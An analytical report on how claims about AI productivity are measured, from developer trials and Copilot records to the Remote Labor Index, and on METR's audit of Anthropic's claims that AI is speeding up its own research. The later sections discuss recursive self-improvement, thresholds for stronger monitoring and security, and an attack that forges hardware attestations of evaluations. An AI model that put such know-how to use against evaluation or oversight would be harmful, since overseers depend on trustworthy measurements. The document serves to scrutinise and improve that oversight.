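Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear saving, though the intervals don't rule out a useful one. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a saving among the new programmers only if the true saving was at least about 16%.

METR's more serious reason to distrust the results is that between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand, since they might be randomly assigned to the group without AI. Others declined to join the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it less attractive to spend a day on something AI could do quickly.

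Withholding these tasks biases the result downwards. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four. The average saving is 34%. If the programmer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of

$$\frac{6 \times 10\% + 1 \times 70\%}{7} \approx 19\%.$$

That is correct for the seven submitted tasks but much too low for the programmer's work as a whole.

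METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound. This assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, but those in the first trial expected AI to save them a lot of time when it was slowing them down. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tested the assumption on METR's public data. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. Their predictions seem to have been somewhat informative, though TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because high cut-offs produced bigger differences. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing, and that AI would have saved about as much time in those cases as in the best cases in the data. That raised the estimated overall saving from 6% to 20%, but nobody can check this without the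 missing tasks.

Some programmers were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks first, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report their time, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

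METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. A short, intensive trial with higher pay might persuade more people to agree to work without AI, but it would cost more per hour. Assigning the tasks would stop programmers from withholding any, but the trial would no longer measure the work they normally choose. METR could also randomly choose which programmers get AI for all of their work. Programmers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. This trial would also be less precise, because it would compare 57 people instead of hundreds of tasks.

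### What Microsoft's software recorded

Workers can't withhold tasks when the software they already use records everything they do in it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used such records for the enlarged Copilot experiment, in which a random subset of 7,137 office workers got a licence. Microsoft had a stake in the results. Its marketing team recruited the 66 firms, its products collected the data, and three of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research. The fourth was at Harvard Business School.

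Workers with a licence spent 1.3 hours less a week on email than the others, out of about 11.7 hours before the experiment. (The later update gives 1.4 hours.) For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours. They didn't simply compare regular users with everyone else, because people who choose to use Copilot a lot may differ in other ways. Instead, they divided the average effect of a licence by its effect on the share of workers who became regular users:

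$$\text{saving for regular users} = \frac{1.29 \text{ hours}}{\text{increase in the share of regular users}} \approx \frac{1.29}{0.36} \approx 3.6 \text{ hours}$$

The published numbers imply the 36%. The method attributes the whole saving to regular users and none to occasional users. If another 50% of workers used Copilot occasionally and saved half an hour each, they would account for 0.25 of the 1.29 hours, and the saving for regular users would fall to about 2.9 hours. The 1.3 hours doesn't depend on how the saving is divided between the two groups, so it is the safer figure for an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone.

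Meetings didn't get shorter, although workers used Copilot most often in the meeting program. Workers also didn't complete significantly more documents. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a worker can change how they handle email without consulting anyone, but has to agree with colleagues to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence, so a company that gave Copilot to everyone might get a different result.

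Microsoft's records are also limited because they include how long someone spent in Outlook but not what they wrote or how good it was. Regular users gained about four hours a week of "concentration time", which Microsoft defines as blocks of at least 30 minutes without email activity. A person could spend such a block writing a report or eating lunch.

### Pay and hours in Danish records

Government records are further removed from AI companies. Humlum, of the University of Chicago, and Vestergaard, of the University of Copenhagen, linked surveys of Danish workers to official data on their pay, hours and jobs. Their 2026 paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (earlier titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*), found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

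The researchers worked with Statistics Denmark to invite 115,000 people in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, to take a survey. About 25,000 of them, at 7,000 workplaces, gave complete answers in late 2024. Official records showed each person's monthly earnings, so the study didn't depend on people remembering their pay.

Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% if it didn't. A software seller could present this as the benefit of AI, but the gap already existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's pay had changed since then, a method called difference-in-differences:

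$$\text{effect} = (\text{users after} - \text{users before}) - (\text{non-users after} - \text{non-users before})$$

If users' and non-users' pay both rose by 5%, the estimated effect is zero, even if users earned more to begin with. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown equally without chatbots. The researchers tested this on the years before ChatGPT and found that users' pay was already growing slightly faster, so the 2% limit comes from a version of the calculation that adjusts for that earlier trend.

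The result was still zero for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. An hour is about 13% of a Danish working day, so if those reports are accurate, the benefit went somewhere other than pay. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Employers may have kept the gain, or workers may have accepted the same pay for easier work. Humlum and Vestergaard also think workers may overestimate the benefit.

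Pay is an indirect measure of productivity. Suppose AI raises a worker's output by 5% and the employer passes on a third of the gain. Pay then rises by about 1.7%, an increase the study couldn't rule out. Company revenue would be more informative, but the researchers had firms' financial data only up to 2022. Comparing users with non-users would also miss a change that affected both equally, although several other tests in the study suggest that any such effect was small.

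Chatbot users changed occupation more often, and those who did tended to move into better-paid ones. The method can therefore detect an effect but not what caused it, because people starting a new job may have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

The latest version, from March 2026, uses pay data that end in December 2024, so it covers workers who had chatbots before many had agents that could work alone for hours. Official records can take years to reflect a new technology, and researchers still have to ask workers whether they use it.

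### Private tests and paid freelance work

Researchers can test new models much sooner by giving them work directly. If the tasks are private, a developer can't train its model on them in advance. Suppose a model can solve half of the tasks on a benchmark but has already seen the answers to 40 of the 100. It will score

$$40 + 0.5 \times 60 = 70\%,$$

while on a private set of equal difficulty it will score about 50%. The gap also shows that something was wrong with the public test.

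Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 paid projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and kept 230 of them private. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the index with the company Scale AI. Projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Each includes the client's instructions, the input files, and the professional's finished work, along with its price and the hours it took. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

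Three people independently compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it, and a majority vote settles the result. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed scoring rules, but an AI could satisfy every rule and still produce a design that no client would buy. They report that judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of the judges' reliability than it seems, because almost all of the work failed, and two judges who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be a better test of the judges now that AI completes more of the projects.

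The table gives the published scores and the number of projects they imply.

| Model or agent | Published by | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | Mazeika and colleagues | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mid-2026 | Center for AI Safety | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | Center for AI Safety | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | Anthropic | 20.8% | 50 |
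| Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | Anthropic | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals. With 240 projects, chance variation alone gives the 41.3% score a range of about 35% to 48%. That range is far above the other scores, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only one project apart.

The scores also suggest that the test isn't fully private. Scale Labs and Mazeika and colleagues both say that only the 230 private projects count towards the scores. But Scale Labs gives the 8.3% score as 8.33%, which matches 20 projects out of 240 and no whole number out of 230, so the ten public projects seem to be included. Training on all ten could add at most 4.2 points, which would have mattered a great deal in 2025 but can't explain a score of 41.3%.

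When a model runs on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send even private projects to the developer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page that gives the 41.3%, says the company keeps data sent to Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though it offers some customers an exemption. The evaluator sends only the instructions and input files, not the professional's finished work. But an evaluator who wants to reuse the projects still needs the developer to agree not to train on them.

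### Who judges the work, and what it costs

The choice of judge can change the score more than the choice of model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that the researchers had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly.

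One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client had asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of the room and made the attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents still had trouble using 3D software, so the index relies on human judges supplied by Scale Labs. Anthropic's product page refers readers to a separate document for its evaluation methods. Readers can check there whether the same kind of judges graded the work before comparing Anthropic's 41.3% with the earlier scores.

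Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. Scale Labs originally allowed $30 per project. By mid-2026, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and agents had better software and a second AI that criticised their drafts. The Center for AI Safety reasonably wanted to measure the most a model could do, but a buyer also needs to know what that cost.

Mazeika and colleagues do include a measure of cost, which they call autoflation. It is the fall in the price of completing all the projects when the client uses the cheaper of the human and the AI for each one:

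$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost},\ \text{AI cost})}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

If the AI fails, the formula sets its cost to infinity, so only the human's fee is counted. In practice, the client would also have paid for the failed attempt. Suppose every project costs $200 from a freelancer and $50 for an AI attempt. When the AI fails, the formula counts $200, but the client would have paid $250.

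| Automation rate | Saving according to autoflation | Saving if the client tries AI first on every project |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2% | −23% |
| 15.8% | 12% | −9% |
| 41.3% | 31% | 16% |

At these prices, trying AI first saves money only if the AI succeeds more than 25% of the time. If an attempt cost $150, the AI would have to succeed more than 75% of the time. A client who learns which projects suit AI will do better than the right-hand column shows.

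Neither column accounts for checking the work. The judges took 11.4 minutes per project on average, but they had a professional's finished work to compare with, which a real client wouldn't have.

The index also leaves out work that needs conversation with the client, teamwork, or months of waiting to see a result. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. An agency that mainly designs logos can learn a lot from it, but a company that manages long projects with its customers can't assume the same success rate applies.

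### Testing on local data

An organisation can test AI on its own work instead of relying on the developer's figures. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A report can meet two thirds of the requirements and still need hours of repair, so this score doesn't mean the models could replace staff on 65% of the tasks.

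Hospitals learned the value of local tests from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US maker of patient-record software, sold the model to hundreds of hospitals. The model warned staff about patients at risk, so its usefulness depended on how many real cases it found and how many false alarms staff had to investigate. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

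Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUC of only 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays and found 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases:

$$\frac{843}{2{,}552} \approx 33\% \text{ of cases found}, \qquad \frac{843}{6{,}971} \approx 12\% \text{ of alerts correct}$$

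Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would still have missed two thirds of the cases. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model, as hospitals should before using it. That may explain some of the gap, but it also means hospitals that installed the model without tuning it couldn't rely on Epic's own figure.

Later studies added two reasons for caution. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues found that the model's accuracy varied among nine hospitals in the same network, so a good result at one hospital did not guarantee a good result at another. In 2024, another study from Michigan found that the model did about as well as guessing before doctors had shown any suspicion of sepsis, for example by ordering a blood test for infection. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from the doctors' own actions. An alert that arrives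 after a doctor has begun treatment may count as a correct prediction even though it saves no time.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 result therefore applies to the earlier version, and a hospital needs a new test for the current one. That test requires past cases with known outcomes, an agreed definition of sepsis, and staff who can do the analysis, and a small clinic may have none of these.

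### Metering the electricity

Energy use is easier to measure, because a meter works the same way wherever it is used. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand et al., 2024) describes a standard method from MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf speed tests. The tester connects an approved meter between a server and its power supply, then runs a fixed workload that must reach a required accuracy. Speed, accuracy and energy use all come from the same test, so a company can't combine the speed of one setup with the energy use of another. The paper analyses 1,841 measurements from 60 systems.

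Hardware makers usually run these tests on their own machines. The rules come from outside, and competitors can review the results, but each company decides which machines to enter. The meter on a server also doesn't measure the power used to cool the data centre.

ML.ENERGY, a project at the University of Michigan, measures energy use without the developer's participation. Its researchers run open-weight models on their own hardware, batching requests as a commercial service would, and measure the energy used by the graphics chips. Energy per prompt depends on how many prompts the server answers in a given time. For example, a server that draws 6 kilowatts for ten minutes uses 1,000 Wh, which is 0.25 Wh per prompt if it answers 4,000 prompts in that time and 2.5 Wh if it answers 400.

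In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), Chung and colleagues found that better settings could cut energy use by more than 40% in some cases without changing what the model computes. A figure for a model's energy use is therefore incomplete without the settings used. The benchmark also measures only the energy used by the AI chips. In Google's data for Gemini, the chips accounted for 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh per prompt, so measuring them alone would have missed about 40% of the total.

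Outsiders can't use this method on Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, because they have neither the models nor the machines that run them. Measurements of open models can show whether a company's figure is plausible, but someone has to read the company's own meters to check the figure itself.

### Proving which model took the test

A developer can let outsiders verify a test result without giving them the model. First, it publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its trained parameters. Changing even one parameter would change the code. The evaluator publishes fingerprints of the test questions and the scoring program. After the test, the developer publishes the score with a proof that this model produced it on this test.

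The proof can be purely mathematical. In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South and colleagues used zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone confirm that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the secret data in it. However, these proofs require a lot of computing. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, proofs for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would take about 50 hours, and proofs for an agent that calls its model hundreds of times per task would take far longer.

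Secure hardware is much faster. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) run the model and the test inside a protected part of a computer that neither the developer nor the evaluator can look into. The chip then signs a statement of what it ran. This also solves a problem with private tests by hiding the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

Users have to trust the chip, however. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from secure processors made by Intel and AMD. An attacker with such keys can forge the signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre, so it would be safer to run the test on a machine in somebody else's building.

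A proof of this kind would have helped in the dispute over o3's FrontierMath scores, because the fingerprints would have shown immediately that the model OpenAI tested in December 2024 was not the one it later released. But a proof doesn't reveal how many other runs the developer made. A developer could test 27 versions and publish only the best result, with a valid proof. To prevent this, the developer would have to register every run before seeing its score.

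A proof also can't show that the test measures the right thing. It could confirm that a model passed 80% of SWE-Bench Pro, even though about 30% of the tasks are broken. For GDPval, it could confirm that GPT-5 produced its answers in 4.5 minutes each on a particular machine. But the 404 minutes an expert takes and the 109 minutes of review would still come from people's reports, and whether the speedup is 90x or close to 1x depends on those numbers.

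## Auditing a company's claims from the inside

Outsiders can check claims about a company's own research only if the company lets them in. In 2026, Anthropic let METR in to examine how much Claude speeds up the research that produces the next Claude. If the speedup is large, each new model could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test it for dangerous abilities. Before METR arrived, Anthropic and its staff had given several figures for the speedup, from 15% to eightfold.

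### Four figures for one speedup

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Staff, 2025 | Their own gain in productivity |
| 4x | Staff survey, March 2026 | Their own output with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public |
| 8x | Company records, second quarter of 2026 | Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
| 15% to 20% | Dario Amodei, chief executive | The overall speedup of the company's work |

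The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which cautions that the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware reported a larger gain from the same period, on a recurring internal test of making training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 had roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52x in April 2026. The test covers one narrow, automatically scored task, so the result gives little idea of how much faster a whole research team works.

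The apparently contradictory figures in the table can be reconciled by converting an increase in code into a gain in research, and that gain into a rate of progress, because the number gets smaller at each step.

### From code to research

Researchers also plan experiments, read and talk to colleagues, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated what the 8x could mean for a researcher's total output. Suppose AI helps only with code, coding took up a share $\beta$ of working time before AI, and code output has since risen by a factor of $M$. A standard economic model, known as Cobb-Douglas, gives a gain of

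$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83.$$

Kwa set $\beta$, the share of time spent coding, at 50%, roughly the median of what people Kwa asked considered reasonable. The gain would be 1.87x if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3x if it took 70%.

Kwa also varied how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which changed the gain in research surprisingly little. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers move their freed time into other work, spend only 17% of their hours coding, and must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend 95% of their hours coding and need to code only 4.2 times as fast. The gain in research is 2.75x in the first case and 3.07x in the second. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, plausible values gave gains of about 2.3x to 2.7x.

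These results all assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, which is doubtful. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Using Kwa's middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4x in useful code, and the research gain to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Some of the extra code is also for work that people would have skipped without AI, such as when METR staff redid a project's entire statistical analysis just to check one result.

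On the other hand, AI probably helps with more than code. A 1.3x speedup on everything else would raise the 2.83x figure to 3.22x. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5x, but this is a personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

### From research to progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and some of the improvement in AI models comes simply from training them with more computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a rough formula that allows for both. If staff work $L$ times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, then

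$$\text{speed of progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The exponent of 0.55 reflects the wait for experiments. The final third is the share of progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect.

| Speed of staff ($L$) | Where the figure comes from | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Staff self-reports, 2025 | 1.17x |
| 1.55x | Redwood Research's own guess, with Mythos Preview | 1.18x |
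| 2.83x | Kwa's simplest calculation | 1.51x |
| 4x | Staff survey, March 2026 | 1.76x |
| 5.3x | Speed needed to double progress | 2.0x |

By this formula, the 50% that staff reported in 2025 amounts to a 17% gain in overall progress. This is within Amodei's range of 15% to 20%, so the two estimates are consistent despite their different sizes.

The 4x from the staff survey is harder to interpret. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the question or how long people spent answering it. "Four times as productive" could mean that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, meetings included. It could also mean that the tasks people now do with AI would take four times as long without it. The second claim is much weaker because it describes speed on those tasks, not how much value the company gains. Redwood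 Research thought a 4x gain in the first sense was very unlikely.

Anthropic also stated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the 4x it observed, or about 40x. Redwood Research's formula implies that a 40x gain would speed up progress more than fivefold. Anthropic may have a very different model of how research works, or it may not have taken the 4x literally, but it had not explained which.

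The formula is itself a guess. Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, a 4x speedup of staff would make progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast, respectively. The higher figure would put Anthropic past an important threshold in its own safety policy.

### Why a low number can be convenient

Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress, so that the company makes two years' worth of advances in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) These measures cost money and can slow down the staff, so the company has a reason to prefer an estimate of the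 speedup below 2.

Anthropic has reasons to prefer high figures. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures in *When AI builds itself* were unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress would appeal to investors and support Amodei's call in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down together.

In April, Anthropic reported the 4x survey result but said its progress had sped up by "well short of" a doubling. The two statements are compatible, though by Redwood Research's formula, a 4x result would imply that progress sped up 1.76x, which is not far short of double. Neither statement proves that Anthropic distorted its numbers, but readers couldn't check the company's estimate because, as Kwa noted, it hadn't published its method.

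### METR's first review

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its published case relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff.

METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The answer options were coarse, METR's own research had shown how poorly people answer such questions, and the sample was small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a researcher's job, up to 17% of the whole staff could still think that it can, at the usual 95% confidence level.

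Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The mistake barely changes the statistics, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and METR caught it because it could see more than the public summary. METR also objected that Anthropic had mainly considered whether AI could replace its researchers, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it could replace them.

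METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The lack of public reports is reasonable evidence for a model that anyone can use, but it would be weak evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report depended substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

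Anthropic's answer about the risk was therefore probably correct, but people who read only its report had been given a poor argument for it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much more access for its next assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

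*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's fuller list, which includes past gains in training efficiency, records of which employees contributed to which advances, staff surveys by team, and internal documents on research AI had done by itself. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this speedup met the METR team often and helped collect and analyse the data. Their help probably saved METR from basic misunderstandings, but it also meant METR learned how to read the data partly from the company it was assessing.

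METR worked from scores that Anthropic had recorded, along with sample tasks and graded answers. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore challenge the conclusions Anthropic drew from its scores, but it was less likely to notice if Anthropic had run a test badly.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline requests for information, which it did in a few cases, and could redact anything non-public before publication.

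METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free tokens (credits for running Anthropic's models), which it used mostly to analyse the data. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. Donors fund its work, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR could buy its own tokens with that much money, but it can't buy access to a company's internal data, so the risk of losing that access puts more pressure on it than the risk of losing free tokens.

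### Did progress really double?

In results published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Most, but not all, of the METR staff involved agreed with the estimate of a doubling.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other analyses of the scores give different results.

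| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's figure when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's range under other assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |

The first two rows differ because METR had scores from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October.

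METR was less sure why its estimate fell to 1.4x when it included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The question matters because 1.4x is outside the 95% interval of the main estimate. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Changing those assumptions moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1x, which is almost no speedup, to 2.9x. Brinsa notes that, according to METR, most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

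It is also uncertain whether the index is now growing faster or only jumped once. Suppose it rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points in the year after, which is close to the trend METR found. Growth may have nearly doubled for good, in which case the index should rise another 29 points next year. Or one unusually good model may have added 14 points on top of the usual 15, in which case the index should rise by only 15 next year.

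METR considered a lasting change more plausible, because the unreleased models continued the faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a lasting change also fits well, with the jump coming when the Mythos models arrived and growth afterwards at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Because the data include so few models, the next few releases will probably settle the question better than further analysis of the old ones.

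Another weakness of the index, which METR acknowledged, is that it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and AI may be improving more slowly at other kinds of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's records because the company has published less detailed data than the other two. METR also warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like a speedup. But METR could also have underestimated the speedup, since some of the growth rates it saw had recently risen again.

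### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A doubling of progress counts towards Anthropic's threshold only if AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but stressed that this guess was subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share.

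The interviewees gave different accounts of the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written by someone outside METR, offers a good alternative explanation. The scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic began to benefit from the same training method a year after OpenAI did.

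METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but doesn't think they fully explain the speedup. According to Rodriguez, this is because hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but don't explain why it has lasted. However, OpenAI's faster growth also lasted, and by nostalgebraist's account it didn't speed up again when coding agents improved. So the speedup's duration is weak evidence that AI is causing it. METR may have had stronger evidence in the material that Anthropic redacted.

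Staff gave by far the highest estimates. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into answering and because a personal gain is not the same as a gain for the company.

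By Redwood Research's formula, if staff worked 12 times as fast, progress would be about 2.9 times as fast, at the very top of the range METR considered plausible. METR's own numbers imply a smaller speedup. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. Under the formula, staff would need to work about four times as fast to achieve that, a third of what they reported.

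On METR's central figures, the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.8, so Anthropic would not quite have reached its threshold of a doubling. The uncertainty in each of those figures is much larger than that gap. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already passed the threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

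METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

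Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would give competitors a roadmap, increasing the risks that worry METR.

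This argument is serious, because a detailed description of a way of using AI that doubles the speed of research would be valuable to every competitor. But the same argument would justify redacting almost anything informative, whether or not it was embarrassing. Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence supports a doubling, how much supports the higher or lower figures, or whether the company would have been equally strict with evidence for each.

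According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another team could have read the same documents and reached a different conclusion. METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

A company could address part of McCandlish's concern without publishing anything, by showing the full report to a second group bound to secrecy and letting that group say whether it agrees. thezvi suggests a more forceful version, in which the US Congress demands the full report.

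### Two versions of the August report

METR's access was most useful for comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It added that it was less confident of this than before because its models had become too good for its most concrete tests to measure further improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

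METR also read a private version. In that version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

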